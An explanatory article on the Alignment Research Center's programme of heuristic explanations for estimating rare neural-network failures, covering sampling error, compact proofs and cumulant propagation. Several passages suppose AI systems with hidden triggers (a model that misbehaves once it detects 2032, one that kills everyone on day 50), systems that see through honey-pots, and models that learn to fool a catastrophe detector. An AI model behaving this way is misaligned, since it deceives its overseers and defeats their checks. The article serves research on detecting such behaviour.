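# Heuristic explanations of neural network behaviour and the requirement that they be competitive

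## What problem are heuristic explanations meant to solve?

A heuristic explanation is a formal, machine-readable account of a trained neural network's structure, which an algorithm uses to estimate how the network behaves. It is not a proof, and its makers can revise it. The idea comes mainly from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests. ARC wants to use these explanations to estimate how often a network will do something, including behaviours too rare to have appeared in any test.

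A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It transforms an input, given as a list of numbers, into an output through successive layers of multiplication and simple nonlinear operations. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs score well on some task. The resulting procedure exists only as the final values of the weights. Anyone who has them can compute the output for a given input, but can't readily answer a question about all inputs.

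Questions about all inputs need an input distribution, which assigns each possible input a probability. The distribution may have an exact mathematical form, such as uniformly random strings of bits, or it may be one that nobody has a formula for, such as the stream of messages that people send to a chatbot. The expected output is the average of the network's output over the distribution, with each input weighted by its probability. If the output is a measure of error on a task (a loss), its expected value is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. If a second program marks each output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, the expected mark is the probability of a catastrophe.

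Exact computation is usually hopeless. A network that takes only 100 bits already has about 10^30 possible inputs. So one estimates.

### Sampling and its error

The standard method is sampling, or Monte Carlo estimation, which draws N inputs at random from the distribution, runs the network on each, and averages the results. Modern training relies on it. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out that sampling is so natural that people rarely question it, although it may be far from the best method available. They compare it with estimating the area under a curve by picking random points and counting how many fall below the curve. If a formula for the integral is known, using it is faster and more precise.

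Sampling has an error that is easy to calculate. Write σ² for the variance of the output, meaning the average squared distance between the output on a random input and the expected output. The N draws are independent, so their variances add, and the sum of N outputs has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides the variance by N². The expected squared error of the estimate is therefore

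σ² / N,

and the typical error is its square root, σ/√N. Ten times the accuracy costs a hundred times the draws. On the other hand the formula contains nothing about the size of the network, the number of possible inputs or the complexity of what the network does. This indifference makes sampling hard to beat. It works equally well on a network that nobody understands.

Random testing works badly on rare events. Suppose a network fails on a random input with probability p. The chance that N draws contain no failure is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. For a failure with probability one in a million, ten thousand draws will miss it 99% of the time, a million draws 37% of the time, and three million 5% of the time. N draws will usually miss an event much rarer than 1/N. If a million random tests find no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure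 rate is below about three in a million, so a system that handles a billion requests could still fail about three thousand times.

Squared error hides this weakness. Answering "zero" without running the network gives a squared error of p², while sampling N inputs gives an expected squared error of about p/N. When N is smaller than 1/p, answering "zero" scores better, even though it is useless to anyone who needs to know whether the failure happens once in a billion inputs or once in a billion billion.

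A failure that rare still matters, partly because people use AI systems on such a large scale and partly because the inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Convincing signs of that date may be so scarce among today's test inputs that no sample contains them, but they will be everywhere once the year arrives. AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning contests that works with ARC, describes a related difficulty. A capable enough system is unlikely to fall for a "honey-pot", a staged temptation meant to provoke bad behaviour, so running it on many inputs may reveal little about what it would do given a real opportunity. In both cases the disposition is in the weights all along, so one might hope to find it there.

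### What knowledge of structure buys

An example from Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) makes the possible gain concrete. Take a model whose outputs pass to a catastrophe detector, and suppose that someone examines the inside of the detector and finds that it raises the alarm only when three separate conditions all hold. Suppose also that the structure of the model and of the input distribution makes the three conditions independent, so that whether one holds has no bearing on the others. Each condition holds on one input in a million. Independent probabilities multiply, and the probability of an alarm is

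10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Somebody who treats the model and detector as a black box has to sample until all three conditions occur together, which takes around 10^18 draws. Knowing the structure makes it possible to estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the estimates, which takes about a million draws per condition, or roughly three million in total. If each draw took a microsecond, the first method would need about 32,000 years and the second three seconds.

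These figures are orders of magnitude. A million draws will miss a one-in-a-million condition about a third of the time, and estimating each of the three probabilities to within 10% would take about a hundred million draws each. Direct sampling would also need a hundred times more draws for that precision, so the ratio between the methods would still be several hundred billion.

The estimate needs far fewer samples than brute sampling only because it assumes the three conditions are independent, which is a safer assumption in this example than in reality. Suppose that one time in ten thousand when the first condition holds, a shared cause makes the other two hold as well. The true probability of an alarm is then about 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred million times the estimate. Three million draws would almost certainly show no trace of the connection, so the estimate would look as good as before despite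 being dangerously low. Replacing brute sampling with knowledge of structure therefore requires knowing every connection that matters to the answer, and finding those connections is most of the work for a real network.

The example also only partly replaces sampling, because it still uses samples to measure the three conditions. ARC notes that understanding how each condition arises could make the estimate even more efficient. ARC ultimately wants a mechanistic estimate, which is derived entirely from the network's structure, without assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones.

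### Understanding for an algorithm

The Alignment Research Center does not expect the structure of real networks to be as easy to understand as "three independent conditions", and it has dropped the requirement that a person understand it. Its researchers imagine an explanation in some formal language, possibly as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would take this explanation as input and return an estimate. People would invent the algorithm, and a search procedure, perhaps running alongside training, would have to produce the explanation.

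ARC's programme differs from most work on interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks. Interpretability researchers typically look for parts of a network that they can describe in words, such as a component that responds to a certain concept or a small circuit that copies a name from earlier in a text. ARC says that nearly all of this work aims to give humans a partial understanding, while ARC wants to give an algorithm a full one. The difference is smaller for more ambitious interpretability projects. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, considers projects closely related to ARC's if they aim for explanations strong enough to train a model against.

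In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) contrasts machine learning with mathematics and physics. When a simulation of billiard balls gives a surprising result, people have in essentially every case eventually analysed the dynamics well enough for their predictions to roughly agree with the experiment. They cannot do this for language models. Christiano can generate mathematics problems from a simple distribution and observe that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves most of them, but no analysis of the model's arithmetic would have let him predict the success rate, which can only be measured by running the model. He and others regard this inability to explain networks' behaviour as the root of the alignment problem (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), because people who do not know why a network works cannot tell which changes to its inputs will make it fail.

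A researcher who studies a network by hand may notice something she was not looking for, whereas an algorithm that turns unreadable explanations into estimates can be used only for questions that someone has stated as a quantity. The probability of a catastrophe becomes such a quantity only after someone has built a catastrophe detector. ARC concedes that any such detector would be imperfect, and that a model cleverer than the detector could learn to fool it, but treats this as a separate problem. Unlike a story about a network that sounds plausible to its author, an unreadable explanation comes with a test that does not depend on anyone's taste. For quantities that can be measured by sampling, one can compare the estimate with the measured value and see how much computation each took.

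### From latent knowledge to competing with sampling

ARC came to this problem indirectly. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, Christiano founded the organisation in 2021 and announced it that April, after running the language model alignment team at OpenAI. LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, an index of forum posts, dates ARC's first technical report to 14 December 2021. The report was about "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting at information a model may have about what is going on but does not reveal in its answers. ARC's recruitment page, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, describes the goal as designing training objectives that give systems an incentive to report their internal beliefs honestly.

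The 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* introduced the mathematical side of the programme. It starts from mathematicians' habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until someone offers an argument that they are related. The multiplication in the three-conditions example follows this habit. The paper also described a way of carrying summary statistics through a calculation one step at a time, which ARC later used on neural networks. Over the next few years, ARC's researchers tried to turn such reasoning into explanations of trained models, hoping that these would help with both latent knowledge and rare failures. In autumn 2024 they published work on estimating the probability of outputs too rare to sample, and in spring 2025 David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC, wrote a series of posts on the obstacles to this work.

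Until 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no agreed standard for when an estimate was good enough. *Competing with sampling*, published on 18 November of that year, set the standard that a method that reasons from structure should do at least as well as random sampling for about the same computation. ARC conjectured that this is always possible given a suitable explanation, and called the conjecture the matching sampling principle. The standard was attractive because one can check it by experiment or proof. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher, credits the principle with producing many concrete technical problems. It also stresses the original motive, which is to infer the frequency of unacceptable behaviour from the learned algorithm itself, even when no sample shows it.

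The first substantial result came in May 2026, when Wu and colleagues showed that it is possible to beat sampling for wide networks with random, untrained weights. ARC then launched a contest for outsiders to improve on its algorithms. The deadline for the second phase is 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

After working mostly on AI safety for the US government, Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the second half of 2026. He announced that he would focus mainly on its research for six months, with Jacob Hilton staying on as vice president of research. He still advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in September the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the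 risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, which helps explain why his plans for ARC are short-term.

Christiano gives the programme about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the work of its human researchers obsolete. The programme depends on everything a computation does having a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. It also depends on the explanation being not much harder to find than the behaviour, to which he gives less than even odds. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

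## Why not demand a proof?

A proof that a network fails on fewer than one input in a billion would be worth more than any estimate, because no later discovery could overturn it. If the claim is true and the network has finitely many possible inputs, running it on every input and recording the results would prove it. Real networks have far too many inputs for that, but someone who understands how a network works might be able to write a much shorter proof. ARC funded an experiment to find out how much shorter.

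### Proofs about a network that picks the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers from different random seeds (starting points) to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformer is the design behind today's language models. Its central part, attention, calculates how much weight to give each item of the input, and these networks consisted of a single attention step and little else. They had only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so the researchers could compare every proof with the networks' true performance. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

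All 151 networks work in much the same way. Attention gives each number a score that rises with the number's size and a weight that grows exponentially with the score, so a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output.

Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation, applied to the weights of any network of this design, never returns more than the network's true accuracy. Running the calculation on one network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for that network's accuracy. The calculation is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

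They tried 102 strategies. One tests every input. Another, the cubic proof, uses a property of these networks: if a network handles every sequence made from an input's largest number, its last number and one other of its numbers, it also handles the input itself. It is then enough to check combinations of three numbers. The other hundred strategies are cheaper still and never go through combinations of three. Averaged over the 151 networks, the guarantees weaken as the proofs get shorter:

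| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic proof | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Cheaper proof that calculates the attention scores in full | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Cheaper proof that only bounds part of the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

At this size the last two need about the same amount of compute, but the compute needed for the attention part of the last one grows more slowly as the network gets bigger.

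The cubic proof is four million times shorter than the exhaustive one, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It also works when there are too many inputs to test. For sequences of 20 numbers, testing every input would take about 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3, while the cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. But even 95.3% is a weak guarantee when failures are rare, because it allows a failure rate of 4.7%, about sixty times the real one.

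### Why shorter proofs promise less

A short proof saves work by looking at parts of the network separately, but it must then assume that the parts combine in the worst possible way. Suppose the network's margin of safety is the sum of two quantities, f and g, which both depend on the same number y. Minimising f and g separately is quicker than trying all combinations, but it lets y take different values in f and g. If f equals y, g equals −y and y runs from 0 to 63, the sum is always 0, but the separate minima add up to −63. Gross and colleagues partly fixed this by moving the shared part from one quantity to the other before minimising. This raised the guarantee of one of the quicker proofs from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

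That cure needs a known connection between the parts, and much of a trained network has none. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices (tables of numbers). In the network the team studied most closely, the pattern "larger numbers score higher" dominates the product, with a strength of 7,440 compared with less than 15 for the next pattern. After the researchers removed the leading patterns from each of the four matrices, the remainders looked like random noise. The proof has to establish how far the product of these remainders can shift the score of one number relative to another. The largest actual shift is below 1.85. In the same units, raising a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the noise hardly matters.

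A proof that avoids multiplying out the noise can only bound the shift. One way to do this is to find the most that each matrix can stretch any input and multiply the four factors, roughly 4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 4, or about 30. This allows a shift of about 43. The real shift could be that large only if each matrix sent the direction it stretches most exactly onto the direction that the next one stretches most. Unrelated matrices almost never line up like this, but a proof would have to rule it out for these particular matrices, and that means multiplying them, which is the work the proof was meant to avoid.

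Other methods gave bounds between 5.67 and 2,732. One that takes compute proportional to the number of weights gave 97, which is too loose to rule out the network selecting a number 13 below the largest. With that method, the guarantee for this network fell from about 64% to 29%.

The gap between the worst case and the typical case grows with the size of the network. Ten thousand independent errors of 0.01, each as likely to be positive as negative, add up to 100 in the worst case but typically to about 1. The gap also grows with depth, because each layer's bound builds on the one before. If each layer makes the bound three times looser, the bound is about 59,000 times too loose after ten layers.

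Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, had the same difficulty with a network that adds numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours. They found that a layer of 512 units approximates an integral by adding up rectangles under a curve. The approximation is off by 3% to 5%, but the best error bound they could prove without trying all inputs was 48% to 70%. One reason for the gap is that the errors partly cancel where the rectangles crowd together in one stretch of the curve and thin out in the next, and the team had no efficient way to calculate how much.

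### Proving that there is no pattern

To do better, a short proof must give a reason why the leftover terms do not line up, and the only reason may be that nothing makes them line up. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* treats this as an example of the familiar mathematical difficulty of proving that structure is absent.

One would expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, since nothing about π seems to favour any of them, but nobody has proved it. According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. If odd and even values occur as randomly as coin flips, a number is tripled once and halved twice on average between one odd value and the next, so it shrinks to about three quarters of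 its size and should eventually come down. A proof would have to show that no starting number has a pattern of odd and even steps that prevents this. Nobody has found such a proof, and for natural generalisations of the problem no algorithm can settle every case.

Cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data into short strings that look random, are designed to be in the same position. The natural guess is that each output bit is 1 half the time, but no one knows how to prove that no hidden pattern makes this guess wrong.

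Researchers who interpret networks already reason without proof. Suppose an image network has a unit that detects curves and passes its signal to a later curve detector. A proof about the later unit would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the signal. In practice, researchers assume there isn't one until somebody finds it. ARC concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks.

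Gross and colleagues draw a milder conclusion. They see a loose bound as a sign of incomplete understanding, and expect bounds to tighten as interpretability improves. The trick with the shared quantity supports this view, since it doubled a guarantee without extra computation. But they also suspect that in many cases there is no short description of why small errors fail to compound. They point out that errors can stay under control even in networks with random weights, where training has put no mechanism to discover. If they are right, better understanding will tighten some bounds and leave others too loose to be useful. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of the typical case.

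### Verification since 2024

Later work has not closed the gap. One bottleneck was that somebody had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the values in all of a model's layers with one shared set of features. If ε_l is a bound on the error of this description at layer l, the proof uses the rule

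ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_(l−1) + δ_l,

where K_l is the most by which layer l can magnify a difference and δ_l is the new error that the layer adds. Repeating the rule multiplies the first layer's error by every later K. For a small language model trained on children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within single layers of one type, but none for the model as a whole.

Other projects have obtained firmer results by claiming less. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports checking one mechanism, which closes quotation marks, in a network the size of GPT-2. The check covers a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, and the researchers first removed the network's normalisation steps and replaced some of its attention components with short programs. *BlockCert* (2025) includes a computer-checked theorem about how errors in successive blocks of a transformer combine. Applying the theorem to real models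 requires assuming a limit on how much each block magnifies differences and measuring the blocks' errors, so the result is not guaranteed for all inputs.

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) study robustness proofs for transformers that classify the sentiment of a text. They note that existing methods often raise false alarms because they bound the outputs too loosely, and they propose tighter bounds. Such advances may be valuable for small or carefully restricted systems, but none of them establishes a limit on how often an unmodified language model will misbehave across all its inputs.

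### Estimating the noise instead of bounding it

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried the alternative on the same kind of transformer while visiting ARC. His network takes ten different numbers from a range of 64 and assigns each possible answer a probability. The algorithm estimates the network's "soft accuracy", the average probability it assigns to the right answer, without running the network on any of the roughly 5.5 × 10^17 possible inputs.

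For each possible value of the largest number, the algorithm follows the distributions of the intermediate quantities through the network, storing each distribution as ten averages, one for each tenth of its values from lowest to highest. The distributions of the attention scores follow almost exactly from the matrices. Turning scores into weights depends on how the scores of different positions vary together, but the algorithm treats them as independent. It makes the same assumption when it adds up the contributions to each output. Finally, it averages over the possible values of the largest number.

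The estimate was 0.99992, and Wu measured 0.99990 by sampling. The calculation took about three seconds. The compute it needs grows with the cube of the range of numbers, as it does for the cubic proof. ARC says the reasoning roughly mirrors that proof, with approximations in place of bounds.

For sequences of ten numbers, the cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 91.4% for networks that were right 99.88% of the time. It therefore allows about seventy times as many errors as the networks made, whereas Wu's estimate of the probability given to wrong answers was off by about a fifth. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the proof covers sequences with repeated numbers, counts each answer as right or wrong, and comes from 151 networks, while Wu's figure is for one heavily trained network. But the difference is too large for these details to explain.

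### What an estimate gives up

Wu's estimate was also slightly too favourable, and a proof cannot err in that direction. The bias was stronger when he made 100 copies of the trained network and added different random noise to the weights of each. On average, the estimator put their accuracy about 2.5 percentage points too high. Storing each distribution as more than ten values consistently lowered the estimates, so they depend partly on an arbitrary setting. The error cannot be detected from the output alone. Wu measured it by running the networks on 10,000 inputs and comparing the results, which would not work for a failure too rare to sample.

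Number theory has a cleaner example of a heuristic argument that fails without warning. Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions a heuristic argument for it that Erdős and Ulam gave in 1971, before the theorem was proved. A simple version multiplies the number of sums aⁿ + bⁿ of a given size by the chance that a random number of that size is an nth power. For any exponent of four or more, the expected number of solutions is finite, which fits the theorem. For cubes, the same calculation predicts infinitely many solutions, though very thinly spread. There are none, because the equation has an algebraic structure that the counting ignores. A heuristic explanation of a trained network could miss structure in the same way, as with the model that waits for the year 2032.

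Proofs have another advantage when the explanation comes from an untrusted source, such as an automatic search. A valid proof is valid whoever wrote it, but a heuristic argument can mislead by including a real connection and omitting another that offsets it. The main open problem in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) is to find an estimator that accepts sound heuristic arguments without also accepting spurious ones. Wu was not worried about cherry-picking because his method has few settings to adjust and he had not used its results to choose them. That reasoning would not apply to an explanation as large as the network, which would have many more settings to adjust.

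On the other hand, a proof guarantees only what it states. The proofs of Gross and colleagues treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round, and leave that gap to future work. A proof about a chatbot would depend on an imperfect catastrophe detector as much as an estimate does. Gross and colleagues could, however, extend their bounds to any distribution over the permitted sequences, which would be very useful if the inputs changed after testing.

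ARC argues that a thorough search for structure can make an estimate robust even if it does not account for every possible structure. People trust the predicted frequency of digits in π on this basis. For large networks, a proof may provide only the useless guarantee that accuracy is at least 0%.

But the reply depends on the quality of the search, and searching is hard even in small models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) examined three networks from its *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters (adjustable values). It says it fully understands the smallest but not the largest. ARC also has no established way to tell when a search has gone far enough. It has proposed scoring explanations by surprise accounting, which adds up the information an explanation uses and the information it leaves unexplained. Wu did not do this calculation for his estimator,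 but strongly suspected that the explanation would exceed its allowance.

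## What is a heuristic explanation?

A proof checker takes a statement and an argument and reports whether the argument proves the statement, disproves it, or does neither. The result is always "neither" until someone finds a valid proof. Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that gives an estimate even without a proof. They defined a heuristic estimator as an efficient algorithm that takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π and returns a best guess of X, written here as G(X | π).

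X must be a formal expression that defines a number, such as a network's expected output. It can also represent a yes-or-no statement, with 1 for true and 0 for false, in which case the best guess is a probability. The estimator takes a set of arguments because no single argument is final. If Alice gives a reason to think X is large and Bob gives a reason to think it is small, the estimate should reflect both. Without any arguments, the estimator returns a default guess.

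A new argument can make the guess worse even if the argument is sound. Let A, B and C each be 1 or −1, with no reason to favour either value. The default guess for A + B + C is 0, and a proof that A = 1 raises it to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Christiano and colleagues don't expect even an ideal estimator to avoid this.

The bare definition allows some very bad estimators. One returns the midpoint between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound that anyone has proved. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and are so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. A sensible estimate for their product is 1/4, but the midpoint rule gives 1/2. Coherence tests rule out this estimator, for example by checking whether the estimates for the parts of a sum add up to the estimate for the whole.

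When X is a fact about a trained network, π is the heuristic explanation. ARC also calls it advice, because it is an extra input to the estimator alongside the weights. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, described the idea informally in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan: given a system, you want an argument that makes it obvious why the system behaves as it does. Suppose an AI checks every day whether day 50 has arrived and will kill everyone if it has, but its training covers only the first 40 days, so it behaves well throughout training. Any argument that explains this good behaviour has to include the step "it was always before day 50", which lets a reader see when the argument will stop working.

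### The presumption of independence

Estimators can answer without complete information because of a default rule. If we have estimates for the probabilities of two events and know nothing about how the events are related, we multiply the probabilities. For averages the rule is

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y],

where E[X] is the average of X. This is the presumption of independence, and it gives way as soon as someone notices a relation. Christiano and colleagues don't claim to have invented it. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in essentially this form, and they borrow his example.

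Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. The prime number theorem implies that a number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we presume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Near 10,000 this is about one in 85, so we expect roughly one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. Adding the probabilities for every x below a million gives about 6,250 expected pairs. This total grows without limit as x increases, so if we also presume independence across different values of x, there are infinitely many pairs with probability 1.

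The two events are related. Any prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers that chance. A random number is a multiple of 3 a third of the time, but if x is a prime above 3, then x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time. Its chance of not being a multiple of 3 falls from 2/3 to 1/2, so we multiply the estimate by 3/4. The same reasoning gives factors of 15/16 for divisibility by 5 and 35/36 for divisibility by 7. The factors for all primes multiply to about 1.32, which raises the estimate for pairs below a million to about 8,250. The actual number is 8,169.

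Some revisions are much larger. Applied to x and x + 1, the original reasoning predicts as many pairs of primes as it did for x and x + 2, and infinitely many of them with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The estimate was completely wrong despite its probability of 1. That probability allows for chance variation, such as finding four twin pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 when we expected about one, but not for the possibility that someone will find a relation we overlooked.

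Heuristic arguments can assign probabilities to facts that are not random, such as which numbers are prime. Mike Winer, who wrote the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, explains such probabilities as the odds that a clever gambler with limited computing power would accept. The gambler would give even odds that the trillionth digit of π is even. Christiano and colleagues ask whether any 256-bit input makes SHA-256, a standard hash function, output 256 zeros. If each of the 2^256 inputs has an independent chance of 1 in 2^256, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Since such an input either exists or doesn't, the 63% describes a fair bet on whether it does.

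The presumption of independence can make a calculation much simpler. In one example, 15 billiard balls start at random positions on the left half of a frictionless table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction, and we want the probability that most of them will be on the left 20 seconds later. The state of the table consists of 60 numbers, four for each ball, and after many collisions their joint distribution is too complicated to work with. If we treat the balls as independent, ignoring any correlations between them, we only need to follow one distribution over four numbers, which gives an answer of almost exactly 50%. The same calculation would work for 10^20 gas molecules.

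It isn't exactly 50%, though, and the method gets the small difference wrong. By its calculation, the balls' bias towards the left shrinks exponentially with time. But if all 15 balls happen to start in separate lanes, moving almost parallel to the dividing line, they won't collide or cross the line. The chance that this arrangement holds for t seconds shrinks only like 1/t¹⁵, which is much slower than exponentially, so after a long time the arrangement accounts for most of the remaining bias. The method misses it because treating the balls as independent gives each pair a new chance to collide at every moment. An estimate can therefore be accurate for the typical outcome but badly wrong for a rare one.

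### Two units that are never active together

The presumption works the same way inside a network. For example, suppose a network takes an input x from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and adds the outputs of two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a common nonlinear operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

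Each unit has a mean of 1/√(2π), or 0.399. Its average square is 1/2, because x² averages 1 and the unit is active for half of the inputs. Its variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.

Means always add up, so the mean of the output is 0.798 whether or not the units are related. For variances the rule is

Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance Cov(A, B) = E[AB] − E[A]E[B] is positive if A and B tend to be large together and negative if one tends to be small when the other is large. Presuming independence sets the covariance to 0 and gives a variance of 0.682.

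Now someone points out that x and −x are never both positive, so the two units are never active together and their product is always 0. The covariance is therefore 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. Adding twice this to 0.682 gives 0.363 (using unrounded figures). This estimate is exact, because the network computes the absolute value of x, which has variance 1 − 2/π, so no further argument can change it.

This correction matters even if we only want to estimate means, because an error about how two units vary together in one layer can become an error about the mean in the next. Suppose that another layer squares the sum. The average square is the variance plus the square of the mean, which comes to 1.318 under the presumption of independence. The sum is |x|, so its square is x², and the true average is 1.

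### From means to cumulants

The simplest way to estimate a network's output is mean propagation, which tracks only the average of each value from input to output. It is exact for sums, but for products it relies on the presumption of independence and can fail badly. For example, it estimates the average square of a standard normal input as 0 × 0 = 0, when the true value is 1. In a logic-gate example from the Alignment Research Center, three bits are independent coin flips. The expression "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" is true with probability 1/8, but mean propagation estimates 1/16 because it counts x₂ twice.

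Covariance propagation also keeps track of each value's variance and the covariance of each pair. The mean of a product is then exact, since E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y). The difficulty returns one level up, because the covariance of XY with some other value Z depends on how all three vary together. The method presumes that they follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the bell curve's equivalent for several variables, and this leads to the rule

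Cov(XY, Z) ≈ E[Y] Cov(X, Z) + E[X] Cov(Y, Z).

One reason for choosing the Gaussian is that it has the greatest entropy of all distributions with the given means and covariances, so it adds the least information beyond them.

Some relations are invisible to covariances. Let X and Y be independent coin flips with values 1 and −1, and let Z be their product. Every pair of these variables is independent, yet XYZ is always 1, where covariance propagation would estimate an average of 0. A third-order cumulant, written κ(X, Y, Z), captures what is missing:

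E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + κ(X, Y, Z).

In this example κ = 1. Cumulants exist at every order, and each measures the part of a joint average that smaller groups of variables can't account for. Means are first-order cumulants, and variances and covariances are second-order. If two variables are independent, every cumulant that involves just those two is 0. Cumulant propagation generalises the presumption of independence by setting any cumulant it doesn't track to 0. For a Gaussian distribution, this is correct for every order above the second.

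Wu and colleagues apply the method to networks whose inputs are independent standard normals. They choose K, the highest order of cumulant to track, and start by setting each input's variance to 1 and all other cumulants to 0. They then process each layer in two steps.

Multiplication by the weights comes first, and turns the old values x into weighted sums y. Cumulants carry over exactly. For the first two orders,

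E[yᵢ] = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ E[xⱼ]

Cov(yᵢ, yₖ) = Σⱼ Σₗ Wᵢⱼ Wₖₗ Cov(xⱼ, xₗ),

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight from the old value j to the new value i. Third-order cumulants use three copies of the weights, and so on.

The second step, the nonlinear operation, introduces approximations. The algorithm replaces ReLU with a polynomial, fitted to have the smallest average squared error if the input is Gaussian with the estimated mean and variance. For a standard normal input z, the best quadratic is

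ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

These are the opening terms of what mathematicians call a Hermite expansion. With such an expansion one can work out how a covariance c between two standard normal inputs turns into a covariance between the units:

Cov(ReLU(z₁), ReLU(z₂)) = 0.25c + 0.0796c² + 0.0066c⁴ + …

In the two-unit network the inputs are x and −x, so c = −1. The first term of the series gives −0.25, the first two sum to −0.170, the first three to −0.164, and the full series to −0.159. The algorithm therefore computes the same correction as the person who noticed that the units are never active together, but does so by propagating the covariance through the layer.

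The series converges slowly here because c is as large as it can be. In a random network of width n, the covariance between different units is typically about 1/√n. At a width of 256 that is about 1/16, which makes the first term 0.0156 and the second only 0.0003, so dropping the later terms adds little error. But the covariance of a unit with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. The algorithm therefore handles repeated units separately, expanding the square of ReLU (and higher powers if K is larger) as well as ReLU itself. For K = 2, this gives the exact variance of a unit with a Gaussian input.

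After the last layer, the algorithm returns the estimated means. Tracking higher orders improves the estimate, but the computation required grows quickly. With 256 units per layer there are 256 means, 65,536 entries in the table of covariances, and about 17 million in the table of third-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues reduce the computation by storing the larger tables in factored form.

These methods all calculate what follows from a simple description of one layer, then reduce the result to another simple description for the next layer. Gabriel Wu (2025) named the family after these two steps in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*. His estimator for the network that picks the largest number worked similarly, but it described each distribution with ten averages instead of cumulants.

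So far the estimator has needed no explanation. It works from the weights alone, which is enough for random networks, where it can beat sampling. Advice becomes useful when there isn't time to track everything. A network with 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs, of which only a few may have covariances that matter. In the simplest version, described by Christiano and colleagues, the advice π is a list of pairs. The estimator tracks the covariances on the list and sets all others to 0. Several arguments can be combined by merging their lists. For the two-unit network, an empty list gives a variance of 0.682, and a list with one pair gives 0.363.

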